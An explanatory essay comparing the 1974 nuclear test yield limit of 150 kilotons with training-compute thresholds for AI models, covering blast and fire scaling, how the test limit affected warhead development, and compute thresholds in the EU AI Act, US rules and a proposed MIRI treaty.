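# Explosive yield and training compute as measures of danger

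## What kilotons and FLOP count, and the limits set in them

The explosive yield of a nuclear weapon is the energy it releases when it explodes. The training compute of an AI model is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train it. Governments have used both quantities to set legal thresholds. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbade underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Since 2023 several governments have used training compute thresholds to decide which AI developers must report on their models or test them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would forbid training above a fixed amount of compute, and cites the 1974 limit as a precedent. The paper comes from a team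 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

Explosive yield and training compute are both proxies, used because they are easier to measure than the dangers they represent. Yield, counted in kilotons, is the energy a weapon releases, and it stands in for the destruction of cities that people fear from nuclear weapons. Training compute, counted in FLOP, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, each harmless by itself. It stands in for dangerous capability, meaning an ability of a model that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. How useful the older limit on yield is for understanding the newer limit on compute depends on how good a proxy each number is.

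### The kiloton and the treaty of 1974

Yield is the total energy an explosion releases as blast, heat and nuclear radiation. It is customarily stated as the mass of TNT that would release the same energy, so a one-kiloton weapon matches 1,000 tons of TNT. The energy from a gram of TNT varies with the size of the charge and how completely the products burn, and published values run from about 2,700 to 6,700 joules. A kiloton is therefore defined by convention as 10^12 calories, or 4.184 terajoules (trillion joules). The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons. A megaton is 1,000 kilotons.

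The limit of 150 kilotons was equal to about ten Hiroshima bombs, which was low by the standards of earlier tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) gives 15,000 kilotons for Castle Bravo, the largest American test, in 1954, and about 50,000 for the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961. A 1963 treaty had since moved testing underground but did not limit yield.

Article I of the 1974 treaty, in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) copy, required each party "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" any underground weapon test above 150 kilotons anywhere under its jurisdiction or control from March 31, 1976. Each party also had to keep the number of its tests to a minimum. The treaty bound two states and limited only their tests, so either could keep weapons larger than it was allowed to test.

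The treaty was signed on July 3, 1974, but did not enter into force until December 11, 1990, according to the Arms Control Association. One early cause of delay was that it covered weapon tests but not nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a White House summary of May 1976, explains that the government had held back from ratification until it had a companion treaty on those explosions. The two countries also had to agree on how to verify yields, and although yield is a plain physical quantity, it took years of work before they would trust each other's figures. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they reached agreement through joint experiments in which each side's experts assessed the other's methods. The resulting rules provide for an exchange of data on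 the geology of the test sites, for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and, above 50 kilotons, for seismic monitoring and hydrodynamic measurement, which infers the yield from the shock wave in the surrounding rock.

### FLOP, and what happens when a model trains

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers with a fractional part. Here it means a total, like the distance on a car's odometer. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed. According to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade press article, people confuse the two surprisingly often, even in official documents.

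The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second in a common number format. Sixteen of these chips running at full speed would take about a week to reach a total of 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. With 1,600 chips, 10^24 would take about a week. A developer can reach the same total with many chips running briefly or a few running for a long time, so a limit on the total does not depend on the size of the data centre.

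FLOP, like the kiloton, needs a convention. Arithmetic on numbers stored in fewer bits takes less work, so operations are not all equivalent. Scher and colleagues define the total as either the operations actually performed or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. A developer therefore cannot claim to have halved the total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

A modern AI model consists mainly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does with an input. Training adjusts them in two stages, pre-training and post-training, and training compute covers both. In pre-training, which usually takes longer, the model learns general patterns from a very large dataset. A language model does this mostly by predicting the next piece of text. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance to follow instructions, or to reason better through reinforcement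 learning. In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores the model's attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever scored well.

Inference is the running of the finished model, without changing its parameters. It also takes computation, called inference-time compute, which is not counted in the model's training compute. A user or developer can use more of it by letting the model write out longer reasoning or make many attempts at one problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, notes that the amount used is sometimes comparable to that of a small training run.

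### Estimating the total for a real model

Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. For language models the usual rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 6 comes from counting the work that each parameter causes for each token. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards from the error, to find out how every parameter should change, costs about twice as much again, which makes 4 more.

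"Active" matters because some models use only part of themselves at a time. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only about 37 billion of them. Its pre-training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is then

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which agrees with the rounded figure of 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give. Someone who put in all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get about 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much and on the wrong side of the European threshold described below.

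Meta's Llama 3 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, matching the figure that Digital Magazin reports from the Austrian regulator RTR. The formula is a good approximation for a single pre-training run, but it leaves out post-training, abandoned runs and earlier experiments. A legal text has to specify which of those count.

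### The compute thresholds in law and on paper

A compute threshold can be either a cap, which forbids training above the stated amount, or a trigger, which permits it but attaches duties such as reporting or testing. The 1974 yield limit was a cap, while the compute thresholds that have become law in Europe and the United States are triggers.

| Rule | Training compute | What happens above it | Status |
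|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk"; risk assessment, adversarial testing, security and incident reporting become duties | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Developer reports to the federal government | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 FLOP | Developer publishes safety information and reports serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
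| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Developer needs approval and accepts monitoring | Proposed November 2025 |
| The same draft | 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Prohibited | Proposed November 2025 |
| The same draft | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Proposed November 2025 |

The European figure has the most legal force. According to Digital Magazin, a model with broad uses counts as "general-purpose" from 10^23 FLOP, and its provider must then supply documentation and respect copyright. Heavier duties apply above 10^25. The European Parliament's research note on the timetable, *AI Act* (2025), gives August 2, 2025 as the date from which the rules for general-purpose models apply, at first without fines. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate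 models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU's 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act, but the National Law Review notes that the duties for the largest general-purpose models kept their original dates.

Whether 10^25 is still the right figure is disputed. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, without reopening the law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it higher, to spare their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who favoured a revision. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold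 within months and reported that the Commission had still not committed itself by April 2026. Ansari, writing in September 2026, still lists 10^25 as the threshold in force. It covered only a handful of models when legislators chose it, but MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty puts the number above 10^25 at about 30 as of 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4.

### From 150 kilotons to 10^24 FLOP

The cap that Scher and colleagues propose is far stricter than any in current law. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with three times as much compute as it allows, and by their count between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Many of those models are free to download and nobody can recall them, so the draft sets a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit code and data for review and wait for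 written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

To support the parallel with the test ban, they argue that treaties often use numerical limits because a number prevents disputes over the meaning of words. The test ban's limit of 150 kilotons was meant to hinder the development of larger "city buster" warheads, and they think it did so at least somewhat. As of mid-2025, more capable AI models, which they consider more hazardous, likewise needed larger training runs, so a cap on the size of those runs should hinder the development of such models. They add that a cap would make developers less likely to cross some unforeseen level of capability by accident, a benefit they admit has no nuclear counterpart.

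They also caution that a precedent shows "that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". They would rather limit what a model can do than the compute used to train it, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so they settle for compute as "an available proxy".

Yield measures what a weapon releases, while training compute measures what goes into a model. The nearest nuclear equivalent of compute is probably the uranium or plutonium in the bomb. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, of which a little over 1% underwent fission, and released about 15 kilotons. The Nagasaki bomb contained 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, of which a much larger share underwent fission, and released about 20. The comparison is rough because the materials differ, but under a limit set in kilograms, the weaker bomb would have counted as ten times as dangerous.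 The negotiators of 1974 could limit yield because instruments can measure it. Anyone drafting a compute cap has to limit the input and hope that compute translates into danger at a steady rate.

The same three questions help check whether yield and training compute are steady enough measures of danger: how reliably a higher number means more harm, whether that relation changes over time, and what the number leaves out. The energy in a kiloton is fixed, but Scher and colleagues set their cap low partly because they expect better methods to get more capability from the same training compute. The yield of a test doesn't show how many warheads a country has or how accurately its missiles can deliver them. For AI, the obvious omission is inference. Ansari compared the European, American and British thresholds and found none that covers it.

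## Checking how closely explosive yield tracks destruction

A weapon with ten times the yield of another flattens only about 4.6 times the area, so each kiloton does less damage in a larger explosion. This follows from geometry, and anyone who knows the yield can correct for it. The harm a weapon does also depends on things the yield doesn't measure, such as whether the city catches fire and how many people live there.

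### Blast and the two-thirds power

Blast is a wave of compressed air that moves outwards from an explosion. Engineers measure its strength as overpressure, which is how far it raises air pressure above normal, usually in pounds per square inch (psi). Normal pressure at sea level is 14.7 psi, and an overpressure of 5 psi is enough to knock down a wooden house.

Postol (1986), in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, gives a simple reason why blast range grows slowly with yield. Blast energy fills the volume of air around the explosion, so eight times the energy can fill eight times the volume at the same pressure. A sphere with eight times the volume has only twice the radius. The distance at which the blast reaches any given pressure therefore grows as the cube root of the yield:

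D = D₁ × W^(1/3)

Here W is the yield in kilotons, D₁ is the distance at which a one-kiloton explosion produces the chosen pressure, and D is the distance at which an explosion of yield W produces it. The area within distance D is proportional to D², and therefore to W^(2/3).

Full-scale tests show that the cube-root rule holds up to and including the megaton range, according to the US government's handbook, *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (Glasstone and Dolan, 1977). For points on the ground, the rule applies only if the height of the explosion also grows as the cube root of the yield.

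A weapon's equivalent megatonnage is its yield in megatons raised to the power two-thirds. It measures the area the weapon's blast destroys relative to the area a one-megaton weapon destroys. Analysts use it to compare arsenals, and it is the unit in Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2025).

| Explosion | Yield | Blast radius (1 Mt = 1) | Equivalent megatons | Blast area per kiloton (1 Mt = 1) |
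|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima | 15 kt | 0.25 | 0.06 | 4.1 |
| A 100-kiloton weapon | 100 kt | 0.46 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| The 1974 test limit | 150 kt | 0.53 | 0.28 | 1.9 |
| A one-megaton weapon | 1,000 kt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Castle Bravo | 15,000 kt | 2.5 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| Tsar Bomba | 50,000 kt | 3.7 | 13.6 | 0.3 |

Ten 100-kiloton weapons release the same energy as a single one-megaton weapon, but they cover about 2.2 times the area if their circles of destruction don't overlap. Adding up the megatons in an arsenal therefore overstates the blast damage that its largest weapons can do.

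The rule also agrees with a published estimate for a typical modern warhead. The Arms Control Association's *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?* calculates from the five square miles destroyed at Hiroshima that a 200-kiloton weapon would destroy about 30 square miles. Multiplying five square miles by (200/15)^(2/3) gives 28 square miles.

### Heat and fire

By Glasstone and Dolan's rule of thumb, only about 50% of the energy from a fission weapon exploding in the lower atmosphere goes into blast. Another 35% is heat and light, and the remaining 15% is nuclear radiation, most of which comes from radioactive debris after the first minute. The stated yield conventionally excludes this delayed radiation.

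Heat scales differently from blast. It spreads over the surface of a sphere rather than through its volume, so its range grows as the square root of the yield and the area it reaches grows in proportion to the yield. In perfectly clear air, ten 100-kiloton weapons would scorch the same area as a single one-megaton weapon, so dividing up the yield would give no advantage. Haze and cloud shorten the range, so the true relation varies with the weather. Equivalent megatonnage measures blast, so it understates the damage large weapons do by heat.

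The heat matters most if it sets a city alight. Postol describes how thousands of simultaneous fires could merge into one mass fire, or firestorm, with hurricane-force winds at ground level and air hotter than boiling water. He estimates that a one-megaton explosion on a clear day could start fires across about 450 square kilometres, roughly 40 times the area that burned at Hiroshima. The yield is 67 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, so his estimate falls between the blast rule, which would give 16 times the area, and the clear-air heat rule, which would give 67 times. He expects two to four times as many deaths when fire is included as when only blast is counted, though he stresses that the radius of the fire is very uncertain.

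Most of the energy in such a fire would come from the burning city, so the weapon's yield would not include it. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, estimates that a fire covering 100 to 150 square miles would release 15 to 50 times the energy of the nuclear explosion.

American war planners left fire out of their damage estimates for decades. The historian Lynn Eden describes this in *Whole World on Fire*, and *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) adds declassified documents. By the early 1950s, analysts working for Air Force intelligence had a numerical system that predicted blast damage to buildings quite accurately. They knew that nuclear explosions could start mass fires, but thought the fires depended on too many unknowns to predict. In weapon tests, engineers even fireproofed the houses they built as targets so that they could measure blast damage separately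 from fire damage.

Some senior officials objected to measuring damage by blast alone. In November 1960 George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, reviewed the first unified American plan for nuclear war. He reported that the planning staff "used blast effects as the only criterion of damage", which he thought contributed to "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". The next year, a study by the staff concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur". In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed a method for predicting fire damage, but in the early 1990s the vice-admiral who was deputy head of the planning staff cancelled further research. He told Eden that fire was "gravy", meaning an extra on top of the blast damage.

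Eden's "very conservative estimate" is that mass fire doubles the damage from modern weapons. If she is right, American planners underestimated how much each weapon would destroy, so the United States built more weapons than its war aims required.

In *Whole World on Fire*, a review of Eden's book, the physicist Zimmerman (2005) disputed both her physics and her account of the planners. He accused her of alleging a conspiracy and argued that a skilled planner would set off the weapon high enough to maximize blast damage. In *Book Review on Fire*, Eden (2005) denied alleging any conspiracy and pointed out that her example was a 300-kiloton weapon exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon, not the 100-kiloton explosion at ground level that he had described. Zimmerman conceded the mistake in a 2005 reply but kept his objection. The Hiroshima bomb exploded at about 1,800 feet, and by the cube-root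 rule a comparable height for 300 kilotons would be about 5,000 feet. A burst at only 1,500 feet does less blast damage than a higher one would, which makes fire look more dominant.

That objection weakens Eden's comparison in one scenario, but it does little to justify estimating the damage from large weapons by blast alone. Zimmerman himself regards fire as the main effect above about 100 kilotons. A specialist who had spent decades studying blast wrote to Physics Today, the magazine that carried the dispute, that equal attention to fire might have changed early targeting. The amount of destruction fire adds is still uncertain because the estimates for large weapons come from models and from much smaller explosions.

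### Height, radiation and accuracy

The same weapon can do very different damage depending on where it explodes. In an air burst, the fireball stays clear of the ground, and the blast wave reflected from the surface merges with the original one and strengthens it. A ground burst loses much of this effect. Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007) report in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* that a ground burst exposes about half as much area to at least 10 psi as an air burst of the same yield, and 38% as much area to at least 2 psi.

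A ground burst also produces local fallout. The fireball draws in soil, which becomes radioactive and falls back to earth downwind. For a 15-kiloton ground burst, Toon and colleagues estimate that fallout could kill everyone who had survived the blast and fire within a strip about 8 kilometres long and 350 metres wide. In their calculations, a ground burst kills about 75% as many people in total as an air burst, but it leaves land that people may have to abandon. Hiroshima and Nagasaki, both hit by air bursts, remained inhabited.

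For larger weapons, fallout can reach much further than the blast. The Arms Control Association estimates that the blast from a 200-kiloton weapon would destroy 30 square miles, and that the burned area could be twice as large. After a ground burst, the area where fallout would kill people without shelter could be two to three times larger still. The area harmed by a weapon of a given yield therefore varies greatly with which effect the estimate counts.

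At extreme heights, yield is an even poorer guide to damage on the ground. For an explosion at 150,000 feet, Glasstone and Dolan count only 20% to 40% of the yield as effective in producing blast. But an explosion that high can produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages unprotected electronics across a wide area below. An explosion deep underground, like those the 1974 treaty limited, transfers most of its energy to the surrounding rock.

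The main cause of death also changes with the size of the weapon. As a first approximation, Zimmerman says it is nuclear radiation, mostly neutrons, for weapons of one or two kilotons, blast for tens of kilotons up to perhaps 100, and fire for larger weapons. Radiation matters less in large explosions because air absorbs it, so its range grows slowly with yield and blast and fire reach farther. According to Glasstone and Dolan, four feet of concrete would probably protect people from the initial radiation about a mile from a one-megaton air burst, but only a specially designed building would survive the blast.

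Designers can also change how a warhead's energy is divided. An enhanced-radiation warhead, commonly called a neutron bomb, releases an unusually large share of its energy as neutrons, so it can kill people at distances where its blast does comparatively little damage to buildings. A standard nuclear warhead could have the same yield. Glasstone and Dolan warn in their preface that when two weapons of equal yield differ in design, "the effects could be markedly different".

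A few hundred metres of error in a missile's aim makes little difference in an attack on a city, but it can decide whether a missile silo or a buried command post survives. Leitenberg (2026) accordingly treats yield, accuracy and the hardness of the target as interacting factors in any attack on an opponent's nuclear forces. Under the cube-root rule, a missile that lands half as far from its target needs only one-eighth of the yield to put the same blast pressure on it. A 150-kiloton warhead can therefore match the blast pressure from a 1.2-megaton warhead that lands twice as far away.

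### The people near the target

The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb but killed about half as many people: 70,000 compared with 140,000, according to estimates cited by Toon and colleagues. They attribute the difference in death rates mainly to the land: Nagasaki's hills shielded some districts from blast and heat, while Hiroshima was flat and dry and burned more fiercely.

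They then calculated how many people a 15-kiloton air burst would kill in a modern city. They applied the death rates recorded at each distance from the Hiroshima explosion to a map of population density, placing each simulated explosion over the most crowded district they could find in a country. Estimated deaths ranged from 126,000 in the United Kingdom to 760,000 in China, a sixfold difference at the same yield.

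The figures depend on strong assumptions, including that nobody leaves the city beforehand and that modern buildings behave like those of 1945. Using another survey of the Hiroshima dead would have lowered the estimates by about 30%. Neither problem would remove the difference between countries, which comes from how closely people live together.

Toon and colleagues also found that small weapons aimed at city centres could kill about 100 times as many people per kiloton as earlier studies had estimated for full-scale nuclear war. In their model, fifty 15-kiloton air bursts over the United States would kill about 4.1 million people, or about 5,400 per kiloton. One earlier study they cite estimated that 1,400 megatons would kill 50 to 100 million Americans, or 36 to 71 per kiloton.

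Blast physics accounts for little of that gap. The earlier study assumed more than 3,000 weapons, with an average yield of at most about 470 kilotons. By the two-thirds rule, a 15-kiloton weapon destroys about three times as much area per kiloton as a 470-kiloton weapon. The remaining factor of roughly 30 must come mostly from where the weapons fall. In the large war, many of them strike the same target or hit missile silos in empty country, and the biggest ones spread much of their damage over thinly populated suburbs.

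Some of the harm could also occur far from any target. Toon and colleagues think that smoke from 100 such explosions in city centres might disturb the global climate, although the explosions' combined yield would be less than 0.1% of the global arsenal's. The amount of smoke depends largely on how much material there is to burn.

### What the yield does fix

Yield is a much better guide to an explosion's physical effects than to the harm it does. The same 15 kilotons could kill six times as many people in one country as in another. But for a given kind of explosion in given surroundings, yield sets the scale of the physical effects, and the rule connecting them does not change with time. The evidence is strongest for blast. The cube-root rule follows from the geometry of a sphere, full-scale tests confirmed it across a very wide range of yields, and Glasstone and Dolan supply corrections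 for altitude. The basic geometry is just as simple for heat, but weather also affects the result. For mass fire, no known rule is as reliable.

The harm that a given yield can do has changed since 1974, because cities have grown and more accurate missiles can destroy hardened targets with smaller warheads. But a 150-kiloton explosion at the same height and in the same air still produces the same pressure at the same distance, whoever built the weapon.

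Better design can't increase the destruction from a given yield very much. If an engineer could turn all of a fission weapon's energy into blast, instead of the usual half, the radius of destruction would grow by 26% and the area by 59%. Any further gain would require more yield.

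## Checking what a limit on test yield restrained

The 1974 treaty limited only test explosions, so either country could still build a warhead of any size if it was willing to rely on one it had never exploded at full power. The limit could therefore restrain large weapons only by leaving their designers less sure that the weapons would work. American officials said the treaty would reduce the explosive force of new warheads and bombs, but in 1984, eight years after the limit took effect, the United States began to deploy a new bomb with more than seven times the yield that the treaty let it test.

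### From a test to a weapon in service

A new American warhead started as calculations at Los Alamos or Livermore, the country's two nuclear weapons design laboratories. The designers then exploded prototypes underground, compared the results with their predictions and changed the design. Each new warhead took six or more tests, according to Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*. Even a modest improvement to an existing type typically took about ten, according to von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987), in *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*.

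When the results satisfied the designers, their laboratory certified the weapon. Certifying a weapon means stating its yield to within a small range, according to Marsh's study for the US Navy, *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium* (1993). Factories then built the warhead and the armed forces deployed it.

Certification always involved judgement. Bruce Tarter, then the director of Livermore, acknowledged in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-267* (1997) that designers never tested a weapon under every extreme condition it might meet. Fetter distinguishes reliability, which is how a warhead would perform, from confidence, which is how the people responsible for it believe it would perform. Without tests, people might trust a warhead that would fail or lose faith in one that would work. Deterrence depends mainly on confidence, because nobody learns how the warhead would perform unless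 deterrence fails.

The 150-kiloton limit affected only part of this process. A modern strategic warhead explodes in two stages, a smaller explosion that sets off a larger one. Nearly all the reliability problems that officials have described concern the smaller explosion, and von Hippel and colleagues conclude that American designers could usually test it in full at less than 15 kilotons. The treaty allowed those tests, along with full-power tests of any complete warhead of up to 150 kilotons. It prohibited full-power tests of larger warheads, so for those designers had to rely on explosions of reduced yield, calculations and the results of earlier tests.

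The treaty's 150-kiloton limit did restrain weapons designers. American tests between 1980 and 1984 clustered in two ranges, one between 5 and 15 kilotons and the other close to the limit. Designers with no use for larger explosions would have had little reason to keep testing so close to it. According to *Nuclear Test Bans*, the National Academies' history of the negotiations, the laboratories wanted to get so near the limit that the two governments agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

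### Why the limit was 150 kilotons

Ernest Graves, an Army general who dealt with the weapons laboratories during the negotiations, later recalled that the first proposal was for a limit of 50 kilotons. He asked the laboratories to study it, and they concluded that it would seriously hamper improvements to their designs. They argued that a warhead with the same yield at half the weight would allow a smaller and much cheaper missile. By Graves's account, these objections led the government to triple the proposed limit.

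Graves also asked for 18 months before the limit took effect, and for money to run extra high-yield tests in the meantime. The treaty as signed allowed nearly 21 months. The laboratories had difficulty completing the programme, but Graves considered it a success overall. Before the limit applied, the United States had collected a last round of data from tests that the limit would rule out.

One participant's memory is weak evidence for exact figures, but it fits the National Academies' history well. President Nixon wanted an agreement to sign at the Moscow summit of mid-1974, and a high threshold was the quickest way to get one. A high threshold avoided arguments about verification, allowed much testing to continue and got around military and laboratory opposition to a complete ban. Some supporters of a complete ban thought 150 kilotons was so high that it was meaningless.

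The negotiators needed a limit that the laboratories could accept, and no one in either account chose 150 kilotons because of the damage that a weapon of that yield does.

### What lower limits would have stopped

In August 1986 the US House of Representatives voted to withhold money for tests above 1 kiloton if the Soviet Union agreed to the same limit. Congress later dropped the provision, but it prompted outside experts to work out how restrictive a lower limit would be. Von Hippel and colleagues examined limits near 1 and 10 kilotons. *The Effects of Nuclear Test-ban Regimes on Third-generation-weapon Innovation* (Fenstermacher, 1990) compared a wider range of limits.

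| Limit on each test | New weapons that designers could still develop | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | Types with yields up to a few kilotons | von Hippel and colleagues |
| 1 kiloton, with a small quota of tests at about 10 kilotons | Slow progress on types up to perhaps 30 kilotons | von Hippel and colleagues |
| 150 kilotons | Designs up to about a megaton, or slightly more | Fenstermacher |

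These rough estimates from public information suggest that raising the limit from 10 kilotons to 150, a factor of 15, allows new weapons more than 30 times as powerful.

The number of tests matters as well as their size. Von Hippel and colleagues considered a quota of about one test a year between 5 and 15 kilotons, roughly the rate at which the United States had been testing for reliability. If a modest improvement needs ten tests and most of them have to be in that range, certifying it could take most of a decade. Under the 1974 treaty, the United States continued to conduct about 20 tests a year.

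A remark by Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, seems to show that even a 10-kiloton limit would have restrained little. Spring and Dodge (2013), in *Keeping Nuclear Testing on the Table*, quote him as saying that most new designs "could be adequately tested at yields between one and ten kilotons". They inserted the word "new". Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, repeats the remark but takes it from Spring and Dodge, so it adds no independent evidence.

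Hecker gave a similar range in a September 1997 letter to Senator Jon Kyl, which the U.S. Senate printed with its hearing, but he was answering a question about maintaining existing weapons. He wrote that one or two tests a year would help the laboratories check their computer models and remanufacturing methods, and that a yield of 10 kilotons would be enough in most cases.

Tarter's answer to the same senator helps reconcile these figures. He thought he might be able to certify a design with tests of only about 500 tons if it was similar in concept to existing weapons, but that a major departure would need several tests at significant yields. A given limit therefore restrains designers more the further they want to move from designs they already know. Harold Agnew, a director of Los Alamos in the 1970s, had made a similar distinction in 1977, when he wrote that tests below 5 or 10 kilotons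 could do little to improve the American arsenal, as opposed to maintaining it.

### Large warheads after 1976

The United States began to deploy the B83, a 1.1-megaton bomb, in 1984. Fenstermacher cites it as evidence that tests at 150 kilotons are apparently enough to certify a new warhead of more than a megaton. The deployment date alone does not prove this, because the designers could also draw on high-yield tests from before 1976. Either way, the limit did not keep the bomb out of service.

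Tarter told the senators that his laboratory was still highly confident in its high-yield weapons despite more than 20 years without a test above 150 kilotons. He credited the many high-yield tests before the treaty, a thorough scientific understanding of such explosions and the judgement of people who had designed and tested the weapons.

The W88, the warhead the United States designed for its Trident II submarine missile, is a second case. The usual public estimate of its yield is 475 kilotons, about three times the test limit, and it entered service around 1990. The government chose the W88 over a safer but heavier alternative in 1983, according to Marsh, well after the limit took effect.

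Opponents of the treaty thought the limit had done real damage. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), the conservative Heritage Foundation's case against ratification, argues that the limit prevented the development of new weapons above a few hundred kilotons. The B83 contradicts this. The same paper lists a new bomb for the B-52 among the weapons that the United States could not test at full yield in their final form, which concedes that the bomb was going ahead without the test.

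The foundation also complained, more plausibly, that the United States had to use older, less advanced warhead designs for the Trident II and the land-based MX missile, because only those had passed full-power tests before the limit. Fetter, however, observes that nearly every American delivery system received a custom-designed warhead. They may both be partly right, since a new warhead can still take its high-yield part from an older design. If so, the limit made designers of large weapons more conservative but did not make the weapons small. In 1983, two Livermore managers similarly blamed the treaty for an apparent plateau in warhead design, though the laboratories had an interest in fewer restrictions.

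The foundation also argued that new Soviet missiles of the late 1970s carried warheads in the megaton range, and that Moscow was unlikely to have deployed them without testing well above 150 kilotons. The B83 weakens that inference because it shows that a country could deploy a megaton-range weapon while keeping to the limit.

The official claim about explosive force is most plausible for new weapons of several megatons, because designers would have had to extrapolate furthest for those and might have refused to certify them. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues could be right in their more cautious view that the limit hindered larger "city busters" at least somewhat. But the Heritage Foundation complained that American planners had favoured small missiles with small warheads since the 1960s, so the United States might not have built many new weapons that large anyway.

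### Weight, accuracy and special effects

Weapon designers had goals other than higher yields. In 1987 the US Department of Energy opposed a complete test ban partly because it wanted the best possible ratio of yield to weight, which would let the country threaten hardened Soviet targets without too much damage to the area around them.

Marsh writes that if the Navy had chosen a safer but heavier chemical explosive for the Trident II's warheads, it would have had to give up a modest amount of yield, about 10% of the missile's maximum range, or one of its eight warheads. The Navy kept the performance and did without the safer explosive. Lighter designs made an arsenal more capable in ways that a limit on test yield did not cover.

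Missile guidance could be improved without nuclear tests. In 1992 an advisory panel to the Defense Department considered putting the older, less powerful W76 warhead on the Trident II instead of additional W88s. Preliminary studies found that, with an updated guidance system, the W76 had an adequate chance of destroying the hardened targets that the existing W88s did not cover.

The limit also did not restrain some weapons with special effects. A neutron warhead of about 1 kiloton could be tested at full power, since the treaty allowed tests of up to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the laboratories worked on directed-energy weapons, which would convert part of the energy of a nuclear explosion into a beam of X-rays, microwaves or fast particles. Congress provided $350 million for this research in each of the fiscal years 1987 and 1988, according to Fenstermacher, and the laboratories tested at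 least three of the concepts in nuclear explosions.

The limit may have restrained development of the X-ray laser more than that of ordinary warheads. Fenstermacher suspected that the laser might not scale up predictably, in which case designers could not develop it without testing at full yield. Fetter saw no reasonable prospect that it would work in any case.

Designers preferred small warheads before the treaty, and weight was already the laboratories' main argument when they objected to 50 kilotons. So none of this shows that the treaty pushed designers away from high yields. The limit mostly left them free to continue what they were already doing.

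### How much of the contrast with compute remains

A warhead's yield is physically tied to the destruction it causes, but test yield affected deployed warheads through the designers' confidence in them. That link was loose and depended on what the designers already knew. The same 150-kiloton limit would have restrained a country with no record of high-yield tests much more than it restrained the United States. The yield limit therefore also worked through a proxy, so Scher and colleagues' precedent is closer to a compute cap than one would expect from the physics of blast.

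An announced compute cap would give AI developers the same reason to hurry that the laboratories had in 1974, before the test limit took effect. The models they finished in time would remain, as the test data did. Scher and colleagues propose a separate cap for existing models, but the 1974 treaty had no equivalent, so designers could use their old results indefinitely.

A compute cap is in one respect a more direct restraint than a limit on test yield. The yield limit kept governments from proving that a large warhead worked, but they could still build one and put it on a missile. A compute cap prevents developers from training a model that exceeds it, so no such model exists to cause harm.

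The yield limit worked only because it left weapon designers uncertain, and a compute cap cannot rely on the same uncertainty. The treaty prevented the designers of the B83 from testing it at full yield to see whether it worked as they expected, but a developer who finds a way to get more capability from less compute can run the finished model and see what it does.

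## Checking how well training compute predicts dangerous capability

When two AI models come out at about the same time, one trained with a thousand times as much compute as the other will very probably score higher on tests. A threefold difference is only a weak predictor of which model is better. Most of the evidence is also limited to test scores, which don't directly measure the ability to cause harm.

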